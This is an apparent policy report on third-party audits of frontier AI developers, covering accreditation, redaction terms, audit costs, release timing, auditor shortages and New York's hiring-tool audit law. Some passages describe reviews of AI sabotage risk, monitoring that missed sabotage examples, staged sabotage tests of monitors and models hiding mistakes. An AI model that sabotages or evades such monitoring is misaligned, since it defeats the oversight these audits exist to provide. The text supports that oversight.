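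Accreditation alone has a poor record. Gujarat certified its auditors, and the French breast implant maker's auditor was officially authorised. Both schemes vetted auditors much better than they checked the auditors' work.

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Garcia and Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) goes further and calls on Congress to create a clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, with direct government oversight of the audit firms. Developers that opted in would pay a fee to finance the audits, and the clearinghouse would assign the auditors. This combines two of the main features of the Gujarat experiment, central payment and neutral assignment. The clearinghouse should also conduct surprise repeat checks, because much of the effect of the other changes in Gujarat depended on them.

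Random assignment is harder in AI, which has only a handful of auditors, than in Gujarat, which had dozens. AI auditors also specialise, so a group that works on biology can't replace one that studies deception. A clearinghouse could instead offer the developer two or three suitable auditors and let it reject one, with a written reason such as a conflict of interest. This would give the developer some protection against an auditor it distrusts without letting it seek out the most lenient one.

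Private accreditation could start sooner than a federal body. But an accreditor funded by auditors' fees loses money when it rejects applicants, which is a version of the auditee-pays problem. Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer government involvement, though they warn that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. They therefore want Congress to ensure that agencies can still oversee private auditors.

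Brundage and colleagues propose an AI counterpart to the PCAOB, the US board that inspects company auditors. It would keep checking auditors after they qualified. Its inspectors would need to read unredacted reports, repeat some of the tests and question the audit team without the developer present. They could then publish how often each auditor missed something the inspectors found. A public error rate would give auditors a reason to be accurate, which would help counter their incentive to be lenient with developers they depend on for access.

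Two parties can put a small version of this in a contract without waiting for a law. They can name a second auditor, pay it a fixed fee in advance, and have it repeat a random fifth of the first auditor's tests and record checks. The first auditor shouldn't know which fifth. If the second auditor finds a serious fault that the first one missed or left out, both auditors' accounts should go to an outside reviewer whom the developer can't dismiss.

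## Agreeing what may be published

Even a well-chosen, well-paid and thorough auditor may not be free to publish what it found. In some agreements, the developer must approve the whole text. In others, it can remove certain kinds of information but has no say over the conclusions. Occasionally the auditor can publish whatever it likes. How much trust a favourable report deserves depends on which of these terms applied.

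### What a favourable report is worth

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, as they had METR's report on an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Such approval can be harmless. Lucas Sato of METR has listed what METR cut from its report on GPT-5: details of a questionnaire, some long extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said that the cuts did not affect the conclusions or tone. But outsiders have to take his word for this, because they can't tell from a published report whether the company softened it.

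The earlier formula for clean reports can be extended to show the possible damage. Let *p* again be the chance of a fault before the audit and *d* the chance that the audit detects it. Let *r* be the share of damaging findings that the developer removes or softens until the report reads as favourable. Then

*chance of a fault after a favourable report = p(1 − d(1 − r)) / (1 − pd(1 − r))*

With *p* at 20% and *d* at 80%, the chance rises from about 5% to 13% if the developer hides half the damaging findings. If it hides all of them, the chance is still 20%, so the reader has learned nothing.

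If the developer can veto a report but can't edit it, any favourable report that appears is as trustworthy as one from an auditor free to publish anything, but readers won't see the unfavourable reports that the developer blocks. Suppose the developer blocks every unfavourable report and, for innocent reasons, a tenth of the favourable ones. A reader who knows that an audit took place but never sees a report should put the chance of a fault at about 67%, but a reader who never heard of the audit can't make that inference.

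Announcing the audit at the start makes a developer's veto over publication much less dangerous. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, but it let METR say publicly throughout that the review was under way. An auditor may still soften its draft to avoid a veto.

If the developer can remove only listed categories of information, a favourable conclusion is still the auditor's own. But readers can't check all the reasoning behind it, so they have to rely more on the auditor's track record. If the list is vague, the developer can remove almost anything, which is close to having the right to approve the text.

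Freedom to publish is best for honesty, but auditors who have it usually get little access. METR could publish its tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models without permission, but it saw only what any outsider could. If an auditor that is free to publish detects 30% of faults, a favourable report leaves a 15% chance of a fault. If an auditor with deep access detects 80% but the developer's edits remove a fifth of its damaging findings, the chance is about 8%. The deeper audit is more reliable until the developer removes more than five-eighths of the damaging findings. A drafter can reasonably give up some freedom to publish in return for access, as long as readers can tell how much the developer removed.

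### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October.

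Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models operate. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval over the full text, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

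These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic objected to the description of "all" its discussions, and its policy is to require new firms to get its approval of the text. A right to comment would address the reasonable concern that a new firm can misread what it sees. Readers also especially need to know that a new evaluator's report is its own, because they know least about new evaluators. A week later Anthropic limited the approval requirement to the lowest of three access tiers, according to Reuters.

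OpenAI's position depends on who decides what is confidential. Reuters saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, but an AI developer's trade secrets can include evidence of risk, such as an estimate of how quickly its models are improving. So a developer can give up control of an evaluator's conclusions and still remove the evidence that would convince readers.

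Developers can also influence a report without removing anything. After METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. The two nonprofits also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting investigators after serious incidents had affected how they wrote and redacted the report. A protocol can make such influence easier to see by requiring the developer to comment in writing and the auditor to publish a list of the resulting changes.

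### The Frontier Risk Report's procedure

METR's assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 kept control of the facts separate from control of the conclusions. METR describes a procedure that another auditor could copy:

1. Each company gave METR access to its models and a wide range of non-public information.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and could ask METR to make some of them anonymous.
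4. METR wrote a single public report. No company had the right to approve it.
5. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft for notice only. It made minor corrections and added some information in response to their comments.
6. METR published the report with a statement that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions.

Each company knew which of its secrets would become public, and METR could still reach a harsh conclusion without asking permission. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, in which it had to submit some reports for approval. The arrangement added little work for the companies, since they would have had to check the text for secrets anyway.

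METR acknowledges that a company could read its private report and then silently withdraw. It also says it mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and that the companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

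A reader can therefore place some trust in METR's conclusions about the four companies as a group, but shouldn't treat a lack of criticism of one company as praise. Someone choosing between Google and Meta would learn little. Two simple changes would close most of these gaps. The option of a silent exit should end before the auditor delivers its private report, and the public report should state the total number of redactions, including those the auditor considers minor.

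### What Anthropic's redactions hid

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models' risks are acceptable. Anthropic can remove material from both its own reports and METR's reviews of them.

The system worked well in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR compared the full report with the public one and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each cut where it occurred. It found the cuts justified on balance, after considering how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts balanced secrecy fairly against the public interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. Some cuts concerned how much computing power had increased and methods had improved for the newer model. This information mattered to METR's assessment, so METR asked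 Anthropic to summarise it, and the final report said that METR had seen an estimate.

A developer's redactions to its own report can mislead readers even when nobody censors the auditor. METR's October 2026 review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. However, it had withheld some examples from the public version of its report, and those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR still thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Someone who read only the public report would have had too much confidence in the monitoring, and METR's accurate statement that its review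 had no redactions would not have corrected this.

Careful wording can have a similar effect. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares how the public and private versions of the August report described the speed-up of Anthropic's research from AI. The public version said the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's estimate, but a reader could have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3.

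That difference matters because a company's safety rules may depend on it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

#### When most of the evidence is missing

Anthropic made much larger cuts to METR's own assessment of the speed-up. It could remove any non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The full report was about 100 pages long. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic cut the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would have helped readers judge whether the acceleration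 was likely to continue. It also cut the detailed description of the data METR had seen.

METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted information. It included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than publishing nothing, but METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Redaction does the most damage in that situation, because other experts might have read the evidence differently. If the evidence points clearly one way, a trustworthy auditor's summary may be enough.

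*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues more broadly that nobody can develop safety standards from verdicts whose evidence stays hidden, because the study of how people might lose control of AI is young and has no settled methods. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

Anthropic's fear of giving others a roadmap is a good reason to withhold methods but a weaker reason to withhold measurements, because a rival learns much less from a number than from an explanation of how to achieve it. Yet KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the redactions also limited how METR could present more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

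### Terms to put in the draft

A drafter should first ask for a redaction log, a deadline and published attestations, because these give readers a lot of information while revealing almost no secrets. A closed list of redactable categories is a bigger concession for the developer, and an outside appeal is the biggest.

#### A redaction log

The log should have an entry for every cut, including those the auditor thinks unimportant. Two invented entries show how little it needs to reveal:

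| What the developer removed | Reason | Importance to the conclusion | Effect on a reader who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three examples of sabotage that the monitoring missed | Could help an attacker | High | Less confidence in the monitoring |
| The size of a training run | Could help a competitor | None | No change |

The last column is the most useful. With it, readers of Anthropic's August report would have known that the missing examples made the monitoring look worse. METR notes that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing the secret, so the auditor should be able to combine entries or describe them more vaguely, but should still publish the total.

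#### A closed list

The list should be based on the harm that publication would do. "Commercially sensitive" is too broad, because any bad finding is commercially sensitive in the month a company sells shares. METR found that one of the passages Anthropic had removed from its early 2026 report to protect intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained none.

A workable list of what the developer may remove might include details that would help someone attack a system or build a weapon, methods that a competitor could copy, personal and customer data, and legally privileged material. The protocol should also state that the developer can never remove the conclusions, the number and severity of faults, any broken commitments, or the limits on the auditor's access. If developers worry about a secret that fits none of the categories, the parties can allow a few exceptions, as long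 as they log each one and the auditor may say publicly that it disagrees.

#### Deadlines and earlier versions

Without a deadline, a developer can block a report by never finishing its checks. METR sent Anthropic its 23-page review of the Opus 4.6 report on 4 March 2026, and METR's *Updates* (2026) dates its publication to 12 March. It therefore seems fair to give a developer ten working days to check a report of that length, and to let the auditor publish after that. A 100-page report full of trade secrets would need longer.

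The protocol should also specify which version of the developer's claims the auditor is judging. Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report after reading METR's draft review, and METR then dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones. The revision improved the report, but without METR's list of the dropped criticisms, the updated review would have made Anthropic's original work look more careful than it was. For its next review, in May, METR (2026) published both versions and recommended the original. The only drawback for the developer is some embarrassment.

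METR also dropped or downgraded some criticisms because of private explanations from Anthropic. It marked where it did this, so readers can see which of its opinions depend on explanations they can't judge.

#### Attestation

An auditor can't check everything, so it may ask the developer to attest to certain facts. For the 2025 review, METR gave Anthropic ten assumptions to confirm or reject, each with a short explanation. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce its performance on certain dangerous abilities. Another was that Anthropic had no further information that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model could be.

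An honest attestation can still be wrong. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible, then revised parts of its risk report. METR had also asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, and got permission to interview staff who hadn't seen them. METR managed only one interview before publication and found no substantial inconsistencies.

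METR could publish the assumptions but not Anthropic's answers, or even which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed, so the exercise helped METR much more than its readers. A protocol should let the auditor publish each statement with a yes or no and the name of the executive who signed it. A competitor would learn almost nothing from a yes to most of METR's assumptions. The developer's main risk is legal, because a false statement could later be used against it. Lawyers will want to add "to the best of our knowledge", which is acceptable if the developer also explains what it checked and promises to correct any mistakes.

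#### Full copies for the board

The auditor should send the unredacted report directly to the developer's board. Directors already have a duty to keep company secrets, so this adds little risk of a leak, and it keeps managers from filtering out bad news. Sending the report to the board gives the public no evidence, but recording in the public report that the directors received the full version makes it hard for them to claim later that they didn't know what it contained.

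Directors may share the managers' interest in a high share price, so the protocol should also name a government body to receive a copy of the most serious findings. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read METR's full assessment. A developer worried about a subpoena could prefer an audit with no complete written report, so the protocol should require the auditor to write one and the developer to preserve it.

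#### Delay while the developer fixes a fault

The auditor can usually reveal that an unfixed weakness exists, and how serious it is, without explaining how to exploit it. The details can wait until the developer has fixed the fault or until a set date, perhaps 90 days later, whichever comes first. The date is essential because some AI faults, such as a model's tendency to hide its mistakes, have no quick fix, and without a date the details might never be published. Details that would still be dangerous after that date can stay unpublished under the closed list.

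#### Appeals

Under its agreement with Anthropic that autumn, METR could question redactions publicly without revealing the withheld text. That right adds little work, but an auditor that wants to be invited back may hesitate to use it. A stronger protocol would name an outside reviewer, trusted by both sides, who would read the disputed passage and decide within ten working days whether it fits the closed list.

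Developers will resist this because one more person sees their secrets and because they lose the final decision on redactions. They may accept it if the reviewer handles only redactions that the auditor has marked as highly important to its conclusions. Those redactions should go to the reviewer automatically, so that the auditor never has to choose between challenging the developer and keeping its goodwill.

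## Fitting the audit to staff time and release schedules

A developer may accept an audit's scope, auditor and publication terms but still object to the staff time it requires. The engineers who can explain a monitoring system are often the ones building its next version, and an audit just before a release takes time they need for the launch.

### What an audit costs the developer

No developer appears to have published how many staff hours an audit took. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate the price of a whole engagement at $300,000 to several million dollars a year, depending on the assurance level. A developer's finance chief has reason to distrust any such figure, because section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act cost companies far more than the official forecast.

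Published durations vary widely. SecureBio spent four business days testing OpenAI's Astra. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring, and three people spent six days on the Hugging Face break-in. The last two exercises each took three to four person-weeks. Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI with six researchers would be about 100 person-weeks if they all worked full time.

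METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace of research ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The two sides had started the process earlier in the year, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat. METR described the information it received as relatively narrow, and The Indian Express reports that METR's view of what might slow Anthropic's progress changed several times as more detail arrived. Slow answers can therefore make an audit less accurate as well as longer.

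Even a document review can require considerable paperwork. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists what Anthropic supplied for METR's previous review: an internal version of the report with five passages missing from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. If each of 25 answers takes four hours to research, write and clear with a lawyer, ten interviews take two hours each with preparation, and one engineer spends half of a three-week period helping the auditors use internal systems, the total is about 180 hours, or four and a half working weeks. These figures are guesses, so the protocol should have the developer and the auditors record their hours for each step. After one audit, they could see which steps took the most time for the fewest findings.

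Computing power is another cost with no published figure. METR uses a significant number of free tokens from AI companies for evaluations, and KSL reports that it also uses them for research and engineering. A protocol could set a token budget for each test so that the developer can plan for it and can't cut it halfway through.

Legal work adds to the workload before testing starts. The law firm Neal & Leroy advised METR on structuring and negotiating its four-company exercise. Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessments still use individually negotiated contracts. A standard contract would save later developers some of that work.

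Delay probably worries developers most. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6 because of concern about its hacking skills. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* cites reports that the delay was partly meant to let the government finish its testing framework, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped for a general release a couple of weeks after a limited preview. The delay came from government pressure rather than an audit, but an auditor who isn't ready on time could hold up a finished product in the same way.

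### The Carnegie Mellon trial

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, provide some evidence on how people cope with an outside assessment. Working at Carnegie Mellon University, they drew up five requirements from gaps that earlier research had found in tools for responsible AI. An assessment should:

- examine both how a team built a system and how well the system works
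- cover every stage from the first idea to monitoring, and everyone involved
- give the assessor clear instructions
- recommend specific improvements
- come with evidence that the method is usable and effective.

The prototype has a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for each role, a grid that grades each practice from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and a report template. One of the four overall grades is "inadequate access", so an organisation can't pass by withholding evidence.

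Two of the researchers tried the method on two systems. They interviewed four employees at a large private company about a tool for tagging business documents, which the company had already shut down. They also interviewed seven people at a public agency about a tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. Each interview took one to two hours, so the two trials needed only 11 to 22 hours of interviews. The team also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation of the method and asked what they thought.

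The experts recognized the structure from companies' internal reviews and expected professionals to learn it easily. The interviews also revealed that managers had pushed for the document tool to show that they were doing something with AI, and that nobody had properly consulted the staff who were supposed to use it.

The questions were harder for people without a technical background. One user of the housing tool doubted they had been any help, and thought people in need of housing might not understand the questions at all. Staff turnover had left gaps in what the teams knew, and some remaining staff struggled to describe work done long before. Participants suggested asking people fewer questions about stages they knew little about, and replacing some interviews with emails. One expert, a lawyer at a car company, couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to outside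 assurance.

This test was very small and left out much of the work. Kim and colleagues didn't collect the data, performance results or documents behind either system, so the test didn't show how long staff would need to gather them. No outside assessor used the method, and Kim and colleagues didn't compare it with another. One expert thought it suited general-purpose AI less well, which is the kind the largest developers build. PwC, an accounting firm that could profit from selling such assessments, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the work.

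For AI audits, the most useful recommendation from Kim and colleagues is to assess a project early, when problems are easier to fix and the people who made the decisions are still there. An AI auditor could interview a training team within a few weeks of a run finishing, instead of at release, when some of the team may have moved on.

### Cutting the load without missing more faults

Brundage and colleagues warn that rigid standards can turn into box-ticking. The same can happen to each measure that saves developers time.

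Existing records take the least staff time to gather, and they are often the most candid evidence because nobody wrote them for an auditor. An auditor can also reuse evidence, as METR did when it drew on Anthropic's earlier answers for its next review. But once staff know that outsiders read the incident reports, they may write blander ones and discuss the awkward parts by phone. The auditor then confirms only that every incident has a report. To prevent this, the auditor can check a few reports against the raw logs and interview someone who was there for each incident.

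Standard questionnaires let a developer prepare its answers once and let readers compare companies. They become less informative when lawyers write safe answers and copy them forward every year. The auditor can ask for the records behind a random selection of answers. If 3 of 25 answers are wrong, checking 5 at random has about a 50% chance of catching at least one, and checking 10 has about an 80% chance. Replacing some of the questions each year also makes copying harder.

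Automated checks save the most staff time on repeated tests, because a script can run them on every new version of a model. METR has released Hawk, its software for running large-scale evaluations, and its *Progress Report* (2026) mentions at least one government unit among Hawk's users. However, *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns in its guidance for outside evaluators that they may drift towards whatever a machine can score. It is easy to count how often a model refuses dangerous requests, for example, but hard to score whether an agent gave an honest account of its mistake. The guidance recommends checking automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample, and using automated tests as a screen alongside periodic human review.

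Automated tests also stop distinguishing between models once most models score near the top, but they can go on producing passes for years. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities they track are also getting harder to measure. A protocol should therefore name the score at which the auditor must replace a test.

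If several authorities accepted the same audit, the developer wouldn't have to answer the same questions in Washington, Brussels and London. The International Network's ten members, which include the United States, Britain and the European Union, now share guidance on running tests, but the guidance doesn't oblige them to accept each other's results. Mutual acceptance becomes less reliable when the authorities settle on the few checks that none of them objects to, or when each assumes that another looked closely, as the buyer and certifiers did in Karachi. Each authority should keep the right to read the full report and add a test of its own, which would still let the developer do most of the work only once.

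Reviewing only what has changed saves the most time when an auditor works with the same developer for a long time, but it is also the easiest measure to abuse. Suppose that monitoring catches 90% of staged sabotage attempts, and the protocol requires a new review if an update lowers that rate by more than three percentage points. Five updates that each lowered the rate by two points would bring it down to 80% without triggering a review. The auditor should therefore compare each version with the last one it fully audited, not with the one just before. It should also recheck a random part of what the developer reports as unchanged, and repeat the full audit at least once a year.

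### Keeping the conclusion current

A one-off report can be out of date by the time it is published. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training two more internal models between August and October 2026, while METR was studying the company's pace of research. Estimates of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up also kept rising. Mowshowitz recalls that an Anthropic document put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more six weeks before METR published its figure of 1.9. A later Anthropic document gave 1.7. The three figures don't conflict, since the first was a minimum and METR's included newer, unreleased models. But a reader who relied on the first would have had a poor idea of the speed-up by November.

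A simple model shows how quickly this happens. If important changes arrive at random, on average once every *m* weeks, then

*chance that nothing important has changed after t weeks = e^(−t/m)*

If a model changes every six weeks on average, a finding about it has about a 51% chance of still being current after four weeks and a 14% chance after twelve. For a monitoring system that changes every 26 weeks on average, the chance after twelve weeks is 63%. A long audit is therefore a poor way to examine a particular model, but it suits the parts of a company that change slowly.

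Brundage and colleagues similarly want the frequency of each check to depend on how fast its subject changes. They suggest thorough reviews of governance, security and incident response once or twice a year. Each training run, release or serious incident would trigger its own review. Automated monitoring would cover things that can change daily, such as a product's settings and behaviour.

These checks also make up for one another's weaknesses. An expiry date is easy to enforce but doesn't help if the developer replaces the model a week after the audit. An event trigger covers that case, but only if somebody reports the event, and a developer near a launch may decide that its update is too minor to report. Automated monitoring can catch an unreported change, for example by comparing the model's digital fingerprint every day with that of the model the auditor tested. It could also stage a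 few sabotage attempts each week and alert the auditor if the detection rate falls.

Continuous monitoring can become a formality too. If it sends the auditor forty alerts a day, nobody will read them properly, and a dashboard that is always green may mean that the data feed has broken. With a senior manager's consent, the auditor should occasionally make a harmless, unannounced change to see whether an alert arrives.

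When something important changes, Brundage and colleagues would mark the audit's conclusion as pending until the auditor has reviewed the change. Similarly, an aviation organisation must apply to amend its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements. A protocol could give the auditor 20 business days for the review. Meanwhile, the developer could release the update but couldn't cite the old conclusion as covering the new version. This removes much of the threat of delay, and developers should find it easier to accept than a veto over releases.

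Testing after release is too late for a model that might give many people a dangerous new ability, so the developer and auditor should reserve test days well before the launch. They should also agree on what happens if the developer delivers the model late. The launch could move by the same number of days, or the auditor could report that it ran out of time. If the auditor is late, it should have to publish what it has finished instead of delaying the release.

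Regular audits of the whole company can move much of the remaining work out of the release schedule. Auditors who already know the company's monitoring and security need to test only the new model at launch. METR considers these audits much more promising for risks from misaligned AI than assessments of a single model at its public release. The reports still go out of date. When METR published its four-company report in May, for example, it expected AI agents running without permission to become substantially harder to stop within months.

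### Too few auditors

Auditors are short of time as well. METR had about 30 people in the spring of 2026, when The Indian Express profiled it in *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and around 35 by the summer. Eleven people contributed to Kinniment and colleagues' November update on public models, equal to nearly a third of the summer staff, though some may have worked on it only briefly.

Hiring has replaced money as METR's main problem. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of donors in October 2024. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that in 2026 METR secured commitments of about $71 million in six months. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubles this to $142 million a year, which is misleading because donors' commitments can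 cover several years and may not recur. Even so, $71 million would pay about 140 people for a year at the highest salary METR was advertising, $503,000. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR couldn't find enough qualified researchers. The developers it audits are hiring from the same small group, and Hashim suggests that the chance to see the developers' work from the inside may attract experts even more than the pay.

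After Anthropic decided to let six METR employees work inside the company, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argued that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and that whatever they didn't reach would go unreviewed. He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Krell still preferred the arrangement to having none, but wanted the number of evaluators to grow with the models' abilities.

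The arithmetic mostly supports Krell. Six people working 40 hours a week for 11 weeks have 2,640 hours. Reading the 6,000 session records in the earlier sampling example would take 1,000 of them. The team could test two claims of that size and would have little time left for interviews, writing or unexpected leads. He also said that in security audits of large organisations, two auditors make real findings in the areas they have time to reach, and that the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance". That is fair for departments the team never visits, but auditors who draw records at random can support a conclusion about the records they didn't read, however large the company.

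Access like that given to METR's six staff can also make a small team more productive. The METR staff can use internal tools themselves, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. An auditor who can look up a log doesn't have to wait for an engineer to send it, which saves both of them time. Deep access may therefore burden a developer's staff less than a long series of questionnaires, although it worries the security team more.

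Repeatable tests help too, because an expert can design one and less experienced people can rerun it. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, stresses repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise as well as access. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, including graduate students, many of whom already have the technical skills. People without full accreditation could do limited tasks under a lead auditor.

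Auditors may turn down the most dangerous AI systems for fear of lawsuits, because their fee is small compared with the damage a failed system could do. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, but not a general immunity that would leave nobody liable.

Until there are more auditors, a drafter should add up the hours needed to check the claims before promising to cover them. If the total is more than the team has, the protocol needs fewer claims or a second audit organisation. Brundage and colleagues warn that asking auditors for the impossible encourages them to cut corners, and a team with twenty claims and time for three will probably check only that the paperwork exists.

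## Giving developers reasons to sign and to stay

A developer may sign an audit protocol because a law, a large customer or an insurer requires it, because an audit would help it in court, because its rivals have signed, or because the public is angry about an incident. Most of these reasons give the developer no incentive to choose a rigorous audit over a weak one.

That difference decides which audit a developer will pick. If it considers only money, it will prefer a strict audit to a mild one when

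*extra reward for the strict audit > extra cost + extra chance of a damaging finding × loss from that finding*

A developer with a 20% chance of a serious fault might choose between a strict audit that detects 80% of faults and a mild one that detects 30%. The strict audit has a 16% chance of producing a damaging finding, and the mild one 6%. If such a finding would cost $50 million in lost sales, the strict audit adds $5 million in expected losses. If it also costs $1 million more to carry out, the developer needs an extra reward of more than $6 million to choose it. A customer that offers a $1 billion contract to any audited developer gives no extra reward for choosing a strict audit, so developers will choose the mildest one that qualifies. Strict audits are somewhat more attractive than this calculation suggests, because finding a fault early can also prevent an expensive accident.

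### New York City's Local Law 144

The most direct way to get companies audited is to require it by law. New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

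*impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most often selected group*

If a tool selects 28% of the women who apply and 40% of the men, the women's selection rate is 0.70 times the men's. That is below 0.8, the usual US threshold for possible discrimination. With 400 women and 400 men, a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But with 25 of each, the same rates would mean the tool selected 7 women and 10 men, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

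The ratio is a narrow test, since a tool that picked candidates by lottery would score close to 1.00. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process, and that they leave the auditor to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The required tests are simple enough to automate, and *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that does so.

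The law also imposes no obligations on an employer whose audit reveals a disparity, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). An employer with a ratio of 0.70 can publish it and keep using the tool, although a rejected candidate might sue under other laws.

#### How employers opted out

Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules narrowed this to tools whose output is the only factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or can override a human's decision. An employer that treats the tool's score as one factor among several can conclude that it needs no audit, and it doesn't have to tell anyone.

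Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) measured the result in *Null Compliance*. Their 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 required notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but an outsider couldn't distinguish them from employers that had decided the law didn't cover their tool or from employers that were breaking the law.

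Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a ratio of 0.70 could avoid publishing evidence that might help a rejected candidate in court by deciding that the law didn't apply. The published ratios are therefore weak evidence about hiring tools in the city as a whole.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked with the law, including auditors, for *Auditing Work*. They found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and tool vendors, and people disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

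Better enforcement could have corrected some of this. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, the Office of the New York State Comptroller (2025) found that the city agency in charge relied on complaints and had received two in two years. The low number is unsurprising, because rejected candidates rarely know that a tool scored them. The agency had also checked 32 companies and found one violation, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

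Local Law 144 only weakly rewarded employers for being audited, and it gave those with biased tools a reason to avoid audits. Opting out would be harder for a large AI developer, because there are few of them and they are well known. But a developer could still limit what an audit covers, for example by deciding that an update is too small to count. A protocol should define its scope by facts that an outsider can check, such as computing power, and require a signed explanation whenever the developer claims an exemption. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that legislation should require outside evaluations and set how extensive they must be, and New York's experience supports both requirements.

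### Buyers, insurers and courts

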